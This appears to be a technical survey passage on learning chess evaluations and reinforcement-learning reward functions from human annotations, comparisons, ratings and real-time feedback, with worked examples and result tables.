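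For their 2014 study, Wirth and Fürnkranz added the position symbols, which supplied 5.05 million preferences. Engines trained on these preferences played much better than engines trained on move preferences alone, and training on both gave no further gain. There were far fewer move preferences, but each one may also have contained less information, because positions that branch from the same point tend to share most of their features. In the 2012 data, the castling feature was equal on both sides of 84.6% of the pairs, and one of the bishop features was equal in 99.7%. A pair can't affect the weight of a feature that is equal on both sides, and the weights of both these features were unstable.

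More position preferences hardly helped either. Engines trained on a tenth of the games, with half a million position preferences, played about as well as engines trained on all of them. This is not surprising, because half a million pairs are enough to fit 16 weights with little random error, and more pairs of the same kind would repeat any bias in the first ones. The learned engines still played worse than the original Cuckoo, and the journal version, *On Learning From Game Annotations* (2015), reports the same shortfall.

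### Nobody annotates the obvious

Wirth and Fürnkranz noticed that the learned weights undervalued material. They attribute this to annotators marking only "interesting" positions, where the evaluation isn't entirely clear. Being a queen down is obviously bad, so annotators don't mark it, and the program has no examples to learn it from. This resembles Buro's warning that experts rarely lose material without getting something in return.

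In the two-feature example, the pair with difference (−1, 2) requires only that $2w_k$ exceed $w_m$, so a material weight of zero can satisfy it. With a high enough $C$, the ranking support vector machine makes the material weight negative. It chooses the smallest weights that put the preferred position ahead by 1, which are $w_m = -0.2$ and $w_k = 0.4$. An engine with these weights would favor moves that lose its pawns.

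Adding an obvious pair, in which the positions are identical except that White has lost a queen in one of them, gives a difference of (9, 0). This forces $w_m$ to be positive, and the fit moves to 0.11 and 0.56. The sign is now right, but an exposed king is as bad as losing five pawns instead of two. Correcting the size requires a closer judgement. If an annotator prefers being three pawns up with an exposed king to a level position with both kings safe, the difference is (3, −1) and the weights become 0.6 and 0.8, so an exposed king is as bad as losing 1.3 pawns. Close positions are therefore useful, as long as material decides some of them.

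Wirth and Fürnkranz tested their explanation by creating obvious positions. For each position an annotator had marked as decisive, they removed a random piece, other than a pawn or the king, from the losing side. They ranked the new position as worse for that side than the original. This added 60–70% more preferences, and engines trained on the larger set beat all the other learned engines but were still weaker than the original Cuckoo.

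They also added the final positions of games in which a player had resigned, and ranked these as worse for the loser than a decisive disadvantage, but this gave no further improvement. The reason may be that players often resign because of what is about to happen, while the material is still fairly even.

The experiment supports the diagnosis, but by removing pieces to construct these pairs, the programmers also directly taught the engine something from outside the annotations, that pieces are worth having. They could have done something similar by fixing the material weights by hand. The experiment also doesn't explain why the ranking support vector machine ordered the annotators' own pairs less well than Cuckoo's original weights did.

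### Ranking positions across games

An earlier project, first presented in 2003, used the same position symbols and matched a hand-tuned engine. In *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, Gomboc, Buro and Marsland tuned the open-source engine Crafty with 649,698 positions from *Chess Informant*.

They argued that a search only ever needs to know which of two positions is better, never by how much. Numbering the symbols from 1 to 7 and fitting a line would assume that the step from equality to a slight advantage is as large as the step from a moderate to a decisive one. *Kendall's τ* avoids this assumption because it measures only how well two orderings agree:

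$$\tau = \frac{S^+ - S^-}{n}$$

$S^+$ is the number of pairs that the engine and the annotator put in the same order, $S^-$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $n$ is the number of all pairs, including ties. Here are four positions, evaluated with $w_m = 0.5$ and two different king-safety weights:

| $m$ | $k$ | Annotator's symbol | $E$ if $w_k = 1$ | $E$ if $w_k = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
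| 3 | 0 | ± | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | ⩲ | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | = | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | ⩱ | −0.5 | 0.3 |

With the higher weight, the engine's ranking matches the annotator's on all six pairs, so τ is 1. With the lower weight, the engine ranks the last position above the two before it, which reverses two of the six pairs and reduces τ to 0.33.

The τ between Crafty's evaluations and the annotators' symbols rose from 0.21 to 0.64 when Crafty searched ten moves deep instead of one, counting each player's move separately. Engines play better when they search deeper, so Gomboc and colleagues took this as evidence that τ measures the quality of an evaluation. They then adjusted 11 of Crafty's weights to increase τ. Because τ changes in jumps as the weights change, they couldn't calculate its slope. Instead, they tried a slightly higher and a slightly lower value of each weight, measured τ on 32,768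 positions each time, and used the results to choose the next set of weights.

All 11 weights started at 50, where 100 is the value of a pawn. With these settings, Crafty scored 2.4% over 400 games against its normal version. After 300 rounds of tuning, it scored 51%. The values of a bishop and a knight had risen from half a pawn to about 2.85 pawns, close to Crafty's normal setting of 3.

So an engine can learn what a piece is worth from annotators' symbols, which complicates the explanation from Darmstadt. Annotators don't restrict themselves to close positions, since 36% of the *Chess Informant* positions had a symbol for a decisive advantage. They probably skip positions where the advantage is too obvious to mention.

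Several differences could explain why Crafty caught up with its hand-tuned version and Cuckoo didn't. Gomboc and colleagues compared positions from different games, which gave them over 500 million pairs, including many that paired a level position with a lost one. They had Crafty search briefly before scoring a position, and they directly maximised the number of correctly ordered pairs. Their problem was also easier because they left the values of the pawn, rook and queen at sensible settings. No experiment has separated these factors. The result suggests that Wirth and Fürnkranz were too cautious in comparing positions only within a game, at least for a publication like *Chess Informant* that prints definitions of its symbols.

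A higher τ didn't always mean better play. When the tuning started from Crafty's normal weights, one king-safety weight rose to almost four times its usual value, and the engine put too much weight on its own king's safety and ignored its opponent's. At one point it scored only 34% over 60 games. The cause was an imbalance in the symbols, with about four times as many positions marked +− as ⩱, so the tuning gave up accuracy on the rare symbols to gain a little on the common ones. Gomboc and colleagues then took equal numbers of positions for each symbol and each side to move, and the tuned engine mostly scored between 44% and 52%.

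The positions also had to be balanced by side to move, because annotators usually write an assessment just after the favoured player has moved. Black was to move in all but 1,720 of the 154,902 positions marked as decisive for White. An engine trained on such data could easily learn that having the move is a disadvantage.

### Learning from written comments

Annotators also write comments, and several groups have tried to turn these into evaluations. Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy (2019), in *SentiMATE*, began with about 300,000 moves that players had discussed on an online forum. Most comments did not evaluate the move, so they trained one classifier to find the comments that did and another to decide whether the evaluation was favourable. Ordinary sentiment classifiers do badly on this task because, for example, they treat "an attack on the queen" as negative.

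The second classifier correctly classified 91% of 233 test comments. It was also right about the long, ambiguous comments that Kamlish and colleagues tested with a symbol such as "!" or "??" in front, so it may have relied largely on the symbol. The filtering left 15,000 moves. A neural network then learned to predict the verdict from the board before and after the move, without the comment as input.

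The resulting engine beat a player that moved at random in 81 of 100 games. It couldn't reliably deliver checkmate, so Stockfish's evaluation after 40 moves decided who had won. It also won two games against a version of DeepChess, a neural-network engine, that could look only one move ahead. These results show that the comments contained some usable information, but a random player is very easy to beat. Looking further ahead might not have helped much, because the network had learned from judgments of individual moves. To search several moves deep, an engine has to compare moves made in different positions, where "good" doesn't always mean the same thing.

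Textbooks are more careful than forum posts but harder to use. In *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)*, Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro (2023) took 1,164 sentences about 91 games from Edward Lasker's *Chess Strategy* and labelled those that evaluated a move. Their best model reached an F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, of 68%. Many sentences discussed several moves or both players, and some made no sense without the board. Positive sentences outnumbered negative ones almost two to one, since textbooks mostly describe moves that work.

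A follow-up paper, *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro, 2024), labelled each move separately. Giving the model the player who made the move and the verb used for it raised the score from 55% to 62%. But 60% of the labels were positive, and the model mostly failed to recognise the other labels. Neither study produced a program that plays chess.

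Human commentators are as selective as the annotators in Mega Database. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes an automatic commentary system that overemphasizes evaluation changes of 0.1 to 0.3, which human commentators ignore. It also misses sacrifices and quiet winning moves, which people find interesting even when the evaluation hardly changes.

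Later projects used chess language mainly to train language models. *ChessGPT* (2023) combined game records with writing about chess and concluded that researchers were "only beginning to understand" how to connect the two. For *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (2024), expert players annotated several reasonable moves in each position with explanations of strategy and tactics, so that a model could learn to choose between them.

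By 2026, machines were increasingly writing the explanations. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) converts the calculations of expert chess systems into written reasoning, and training on it raised a small language model's accuracy from near zero to 48.1%. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to one of Leela's networks. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the first 15,000 example explanations. The combined model, QUEEN, then explained the positions after its best candidate moves, merged these explanations into one for the current position, and trained on the result, while Stockfish checked for mistakes. After seven rounds, its estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to a typical grandmaster's rating for fast games on Lichess. QUEEN writes the kind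 of commentary that SentiMATE tried to learn from, but its evaluations of positions come from engines.

In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find Stockfish's preferred move in 100,000 positions. When they added exercises computed from the rules of chess, such as predicting the board after a move, one model found the preferred move 22.6% of the time instead of 20.6%. The exercises also improved written commentary.

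## How do ratings and comparisons of behaviour become a reward function?

The rules of chess supply the reward, so a program only has to learn values from annotated games. It isn't obvious how to write down a reward for a robot doing a backflip, but a person can watch two short videos of its attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. Researchers fit a reward function to these judgements, then use it to train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training takes far more attempts than anyone could watch, so the fitted function scores the rest.

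### Comparing clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach could work with neural networks on harder tasks than earlier projects had attempted. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy trained to maximise the reward predicted by a second network. A program cut clips of one to two seconds from the policy's attempts and showed them in pairs to a person, who could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. The reward network trained on all the answers so far.

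The reward network predicts the person's choice from the total reward in each clip. If $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip $\sigma$,

$$P(\sigma^1 \text{ preferred to } \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with a clip's total reward in place of a player's strength. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and a tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

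For the robot in the room with the rug, the current estimate might give 1 for reaching the dock, 0 for stepping onto the rug and 0 for an ordinary move, including resting. One clip shows the wall route, and the other shows the rug route followed by one move of rest, so both last three moves. Both have a total of 1, so the predicted chance that the owner prefers the wall clip is 50%. The owner does prefer it, and with a step size of 0.1, the update lowers the reward for the rug by 0.05 and raises the reward for an ordinary move by 0.05, because the wall clip has one more ordinary move and one fewer step onto the rug. The reward for the dock stays the same, since the robot reaches it in both clips. The totals are now 1.1 for the wall clip and 1.0 for the rug clip, and the predicted chance is 52.5%.

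Like other data about choices, comparisons of equally long clips do not determine whether a fixed amount has been added to the reward for every move. This offset matters if attempts can end early, because a small reward for every move gives a robot a reason to prolong the attempt. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the predicted rewards to average zero. They also stopped attempts from ending early, because ending an attempt when the robot falls over already reveals part of the task.

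The model also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards, which they don't always do, and that they almost never make mistakes when the difference between two clips' totals is large. Real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and limits how much a careless answer can distort the fit.

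The method was tested on tasks with a known reward that was hidden from the learner. In eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as answers computed from the true reward to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot, where human answers worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

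Policies trained with 1,400 computed answers did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward function rewards any behaviour that usually leads to reward later. If so, the learned function is partly a value function, and learning is easier because the policy gets credit sooner.

Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policies learned a good deal in most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro they beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because a policy that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking one.

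A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, a task with no known reward function, and landed upright each time. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, but hired workers made most of those for the other tasks after reading a one- or two-sentence description. At 2017 prices, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and a day of training cost about $25 in computing.

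The timing of the comparisons also affected what the policy learned. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. The early clips came from a policy that played badly, so they contained little evidence about what reward to assign to the situations a better policy would reach.

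### Rating one clip at a time

A comparison doesn't reveal whether either clip is any good. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed people one clip at a time and asked for a grade, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their reward network also adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, with discounting. The method then rescales the totals so that they run from 0 for the lowest clip in the dataset to 1 for the highest, and divides this range into one class per grade, with boundaries $B_0 = 0, B_1, \dots, B_n = 1$. For a clip with rescaled return $\tilde R$, the probability of grade $i$ is

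$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

The sharpness $k$ sets how reliably the grade follows the return. The training loss is the sum of $-\log Q$ over the grades people gave.

The product in the exponent is negative only when the return lies between a grade's two boundaries, so the minus sign in front gives that grade the highest probability. Suppose there are three grades with boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the sharpness is 10 and the clip's return is 0.5. The exponents are −0.83, 0.28 and −0.83, so the probabilities are about 0.20 for "bad", 0.60 for "neutral" and 0.20 for "good". Without the minus sign, "neutral" would be the least likely grade, at 0.14. If the person says "good", training raises the clip's predicted return.

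With only two grades, the formula simplifies to the logistic curve:

$$Q(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\tilde R - B_1)}}$$

A two-grade rating is much like a comparison between the clip and a fixed standard. White and colleagues infer the standard from how often the person uses each grade. If someone rates 20 of 100 clips bad and 50 neutral, the boundary between bad and neutral goes between the 20th and 21st lowest predicted returns, and the boundary above neutral goes between the 70th and 71st.

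White and colleagues first tested the method with ratings computed from the true reward. Ratings with five or six grades worked better than comparisons in a simulated walking task. In a task with a four-legged robot, two or three grades also worked better than comparisons, but more grades made the results worse, perhaps because of where the boundaries between grades lay. One of the researchers also rated clips of a running robot called Cheetah on scales with two to eight grades. Scales with three to seven grades gave better results than those with two or eight.

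Next, 20 people who didn't know the tasks spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. The policies learned from ratings were about as good as those learned from comparisons, or better. People gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they found rating less demanding, although they liked the two equally. The study used only two grades, so one rating could convey no more information than one comparison, and the higher speed may explain any advantage. At most seven people worked on each task, and one person's ratings of Cheetah produced a very poor policy. Ratings were consistently better only among the top three users, so there is little evidence about what a typical user would achieve.

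The results also depend on settings unrelated to the raters. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a report on work in progress, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) changed the network's activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. This raised the score for Cheetah with two grades from 130 to almost 300. When one setting can change a score this much, a modest lead for one kind of label on one task is weak evidence that it is better. Rose and colleagues also tried replacing the exponent with the squared distance from the middle of each class. Some algebra shows that this gives the same probabilities as the original formula if the classes are equally wide, and that otherwise the original favours wider classes.

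### Learning from the order of the grades

In the three-grade example, the loss that White and colleagues use pulls every "neutral" clip towards a return of 0.5, even though some neutral clips are better than others. It also pulls "bad" clips towards 0, because the probability of "bad" rises from 75% in the middle of its class to 90% at the bottom. A person's true reward function may not fit this pattern, in which case training would move the learned reward away from it.

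*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the grades. Its method, R4, repeatedly picks one attempt from each grade and ranks these attempts by predicted return. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and grade. For example, if three attempts with grades 1, 2 and 0 are ranked 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. It falls to 0 when the ranks match the grades.

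Ranks change in jumps, like the Kendall's τ that Gomboc and colleagues used. A neural network has too many weights to tune by trying small changes to each one, so R4 uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

Kharyal and colleagues proved that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that score every attempt higher than all attempts with lower ratings. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the network can represent the person's true reward function, and that the soft ranks are close to the ordinary ones. Under these assumptions, the true function always has the lowest loss, but so does every other function that puts the ratings in the same order. If the ratings contain random errors, R4 fits the average rating an attempt would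 get, so it can still learn the right order as long as better attempts get higher ratings on average.

In tests on six robot tasks with simulated feedback, R4 ended with higher returns on four tasks than White and colleagues' method and three comparison-based methods. The limit on the number of questions was the same for every method, but a person would have to watch twice as many clips to answer comparisons as to give ratings.

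Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from eight people, who could choose how many grades to use. They used 4 to 12, and some gave certain grades only once. From 100 ratings per person, R4 trained a hopping robot to an average return of 1,410, against 724 for White and colleagues' method. On a task that involved reaching for a target, R4's return was −28 and the other method's was −45. Nobody in the study compared clips, so it doesn't show whether comparisons would have worked better than ratings.

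### Praise and criticism in real time

A person can also react while the robot is acting, as a dog trainer does. In TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, the trainer sends positive or negative signals, and the program learns to predict the signal for each action in each state. It then picks the action with the highest predicted signal, without looking further ahead. This works if the trainer has already considered where the action leads. The learned function then serves as a value for each action, although Knox and Stone call it a reward.

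Looking ahead can make the program's behaviour worse. If it treats praise as a reward to collect over time, it may find a loop that earns praise repeatedly, such as stepping away from the goal and then back towards it.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that trainers mostly signal whether an action improves on what the robot usually does. The formal name for this is the *advantage*:

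$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy, and $V(s)$ is the state's value under that policy. The advantage of the action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. In the robot's room, staying at the door returns 0, the rug route 5 and the wall route 8.1. For a robot that almost always stays at the door, stepping onto the rug has an advantage of about +5. Once the robot has learned to take the wall route, the advantage of the same step is −3.1. A trainer who signals the advantage will therefore praise the step at first and criticise it later, and these signals contradict each other if a program stores both as rewards for the same action.

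To test whether people do this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain squares. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, it walked through the forbidden squares, took a detour around them or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 in the group whose dog had walked through the forbidden squares, −18.3 in the group whose dog had always taken the detour and −10.8 in the group whose dog had taken the best route.

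The same step therefore got praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before. But the numbers don't match the advantage very well. A dog that always takes the detour is neither improving nor getting worse, so the advantage of its first step is 0, yet the workers who saw this dog gave the most negative feedback on average. They may have been judging it against the best route as well as against its past behaviour.

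MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method called COACH on this idea. It makes an action more likely after a positive signal and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the signal's size. It changes the policy directly, without fitting a reward function. Because people take a moment to react, COACH applies each signal to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget them. In one demonstration, the trainer gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same behaviour. The robot then drove off. The single reward was smaller than TAMER's estimate for staying still, so it lowered that estimate below the one for moving forward.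 Under COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still. The comparison favours COACH, though, because the trainer knew both methods and used training techniques that suit COACH, such as giving less praise once the robot had learned a behaviour.

Later work extended COACH but did not settle what the feedback signals mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version for neural networks in which each signal is −1, 0 or 1. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyses a variant, E-COACH, under different interpretations of the signals and includes a proof that training converges if the signals are advantages.

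Feedback read as reward can be stored and used to train any number of later policies, but feedback read as advantage applies to the policy the robot had at the time and goes out of date as the robot improves. COACH also learns only while a trainer is present, which Christiano and colleagues thought infeasible for Atari games, where learning takes thousands of hours of play. Comparisons partly avoid the problem of outdated labels, because a trainer who becomes stricter becomes stricter about both clips.

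### When is it better to score than to compare?

Scores can be converted into comparisons, but not the reverse. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether scores are therefore always better to collect, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 workers. Some gave every item a number, and others saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted how many were wrong. Two of the tasks had no correct answers, so for these they counted how often workers disagreed.

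| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
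| Quality of advertising taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Asking for comparisons directly was more accurate every time. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher. Comparing was also faster, probably in part because one answer covers two items.

But a comparison is only one bit of information, while a score can say how large a difference is. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated how well the best statistical method could recover the true values from either kind of answer. For $d$ items and $n$ scores with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error per item is

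$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

The error for comparisons has the same form as for ratings, but with the comparisons' own noise variance and an extra constant. Doubling the number of answers halves the error in both cases, so which method is better depends on how noisy the individual answers are, not on how many are collected. The theory doesn't determine how much less noisy comparisons must be to outperform ratings, because the upper and lower limits on the constant differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

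In experiments with groups of five workers, estimates of the distances between cities had about half the squared error when they came from comparisons rather than scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly the same (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in every task analysed, but order alone is not enough for a reward function, because rewards add up over an attempt and a policy may have to weigh one large gain against several small ones.

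Rating looks better than comparing when the items are videos. In White and colleagues' study, raters were faster than people making comparisons, the opposite of the Mechanical Turk result. Comparing two videos requires watching both, and choosing between "good" and "bad" takes less thought than estimating a distance in miles. With Cheetah, where the clips often looked alike, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. A rater can call two similar clips "good" and move on, but the reward network then learns nothing about which is better. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and switching to comparisons for fine distinctions.

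One reason to prefer comparisons to ratings is that people use rating scales differently. A 4 from someone who uses four grades doesn't mean the same as a 4 from someone who uses twelve. One remedy is to convert each person's ratings into comparisons, without comparing one person's ratings to another's, much as Wirth and Fürnkranz compared chess positions only within the same game.

Scores can be hard to learn from even when they contain no human error. Christiano and colleagues trained one version of their reward network on the exact total reward of each clip. In the robot tasks, it did much worse than the version trained on comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. In the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards, leaving little more than their sign, neither version was consistently better.

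If people give comparisons, it also matters which items they compare. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found that the error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible when people compare every item with every other, or every item with one central item. In a chain, where each item is compared only with its neighbours, the errors add up. The error is also high when a single pair links two large groups, because everything known about the gap between the groups depends on that pair. This could easily happen with clips of a robot if people compared early, clumsy attempts only with each other and did the same with later, skilled ones. A reward network is less vulnerable than these results suggest, because it can recognise the same movements in both groups, whereas the theory treats every item as unrelated to the rest.

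### Comparing one quality at a time

Sometimes a person can't say which of two attempts is better because each is better in a different way. The robot's route across the rug is faster, but its route along the wall keeps the rug clean. If the owner says only that they prefer the wall route overall, their answer doesn't show that they also like speed.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ask people to name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and to say which attempt is better on each. The reward network takes the name of the quality as part of its input and applies the Bradley-Terry formula separately to each one:

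$$P(\tau^1 \text{ preferred to } \tau^2 \text{ on } q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\tau^1,\, q) - \hat R(\tau^2,\, q))}}$$

Here $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$ are whole attempts and $q$ is the quality, described in words. Because the network builds on a model pretrained on language, it doesn't need separate training for "fast" and "speed". The policy then learns to reproduce recorded attempts given their scores on each quality. To get good behaviour, the user asks the policy for an attempt with high scores.

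Torne and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, running each method 20 times on each of four tasks. The numbers are success rates.

| Task | Separate qualities | Overall preference, similar number of labels | Imitation, including the robot's own successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Putting toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
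| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task exaggerates the difference, because only the policy with separate qualities could be told which bowl to use. Without that task, the averages are 73%, 39% and 40%, which is still a large gap.

People named their own qualities only in the toast task, where they produced 41 different labels. The researchers reduced these to five for training the policy. In the other three tasks, the researchers chose the qualities beforehand. Most of the evidence therefore concerns judging several qualities separately, and the benefit of letting people name them remains largely untested.

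The method also collects more labels per viewing, because someone who has watched two videos can answer five questions about them. Torne and colleagues found that each label took a little over half as long to give as a single overall preference.

Separate scores also let the policy combine behaviours that never appeared together in the demonstrations. In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. Given high target scores for both "right peg" and "speed", the policy placed the nut on the right peg in about 253 steps, while a policy trained on overall preferences took about 392.

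How the policy uses the scores seems to matter as much as the labels. In another simulated task, Torne and colleagues averaged the scores from the same kind of reward network into one number and trained the policy with a different method. The success rate fell from 84% to 18%, though the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

Separate judgements don't show how much one quality is worth in terms of another, as an overall preference does. If an owner says that the rug route is faster and the wall route cleaner, that doesn't settle which route the robot should take. The user has to decide by choosing the scores to ask for, and Torne and colleagues list automating this choice as an open problem.

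## How is one verdict on a whole attempt divided among its steps?

When someone judges a two-second clip, there is little doubt about which movements led to the judgement. But a robot's task or a page of mathematics can take hundreds of steps, and the reward function has to score each one, even though the only evidence is often a final verdict such as "success" or "correct".

Suppose a robot has to open a locked cupboard. It first takes the key or leaves it on its hook, then walks down the corridor, and finally tries the cupboard door or turns back. The owner scores the attempt 1 if the cupboard opens and 0 otherwise. For a successful attempt, the verdict fixes only the sum:

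$$r_{\text{key}} + r_{\text{walk}} + r_{\text{door}} = 1$$

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 satisfy this equation, and so do one third for each step, or 5, −5 and 1. With the last set, a robot that can stop early would learn to take the key and stay where it is. Attempts that contain different steps narrow the choice, because an attempt without the key shows how the total changes without that step. But every attempt here includes the walk, so no number of verdicts can separate the reward for walking from a fixed bonus for each attempt.

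### Three ways to divide the total

The most direct method is to fit a reward function whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals. If $G_i$ is the total for attempt $i$, the fit minimises

$$\sum_i \Big(G_i - \sum_t r(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})\Big)^2$$

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two methods related to this one. One gives every step an equal share of the total. The other fits the total from a random selection of steps each time, which takes less computation but makes the estimates less accurate.

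Suppose the robot makes both of its choices by tossing a coin, and the state includes its location but not whether it has the key. If leaving the key and turning back both count as 0, the best fit gives 0.5 for taking the key, −0.25 for walking and 0.5 for trying the door. The predicted total is then 0.75 for a success and 0.25 for an attempt in which the robot only takes the key or only tries the door. The fit can't do better because it has to give trying the door the same reward whether or not the robot has the key.

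*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) divides the total among the steps according to how much each one changes a prediction of it. An LSTM, a neural network with a memory, reads the attempt one step at a time and predicts the final total after each. The reward for a step is the new prediction minus the previous one, and the prediction before the first step counts as 0. Once the robot has the key, the chance of success is 0.5, because it tries the door half the time. Walking leaves this at 0.5, and opening the door raises it to 1. The rewards for taking the key, walking and opening the door are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the robot takes the key and then turns back, the last reward is −0.5.

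These changes always add up to the last prediction, and RUDDER adds any remaining error as a correction at the end. Every attempt therefore keeps its original total reward, so the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions also make learning much easier, because the expected future reward is then zero at every step. The program can judge an action by its average immediate reward instead of waiting to see how the attempt ends.

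The network could predict the result from the final state alone, in which case the last step would get all the credit. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the network the differences between consecutive states, so that it has to retain information from earlier steps.

RUDDER's rewards measure progress towards what the owner wants, but they depend on the policy that produced the attempts. If the robot always tried the door, taking the key would earn the full reward of 1 and opening the door would earn nothing. The same step can therefore earn more or less as the robot improves.

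In one test, only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right pair lost 50 points immediately and gained 150 at the end, while any other pair gained 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned this faster than temporal-difference methods, which pass information back from one estimate to the one before, and its lead grew as the researchers lengthened the delay. The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. Adding RUDDER to a standard learning method sped up learning in 32 games and slowed it in 20. It raised final scores in 29 and lowered them in 23, but two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The gains were larger in four games that the researchers picked for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, and that it can add misleading rewards.

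Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, treat the attempt as a bag of steps. In *multiple-instance learning*, a program gets one label for each bag of items and has to work out the labels of the items themselves. The simplest version adds up independent step rewards, which is the direct fit again. Early and colleagues add a memory $h$, which the program also has to learn:

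$$G = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The function $\delta$ updates the memory after each step. If the memory records whether the robot has the key, the reward at the door can be 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the rewards fit the verdict on every attempt exactly.

| Method | Take key | Walk | Open door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit without memory | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
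| RUDDER | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
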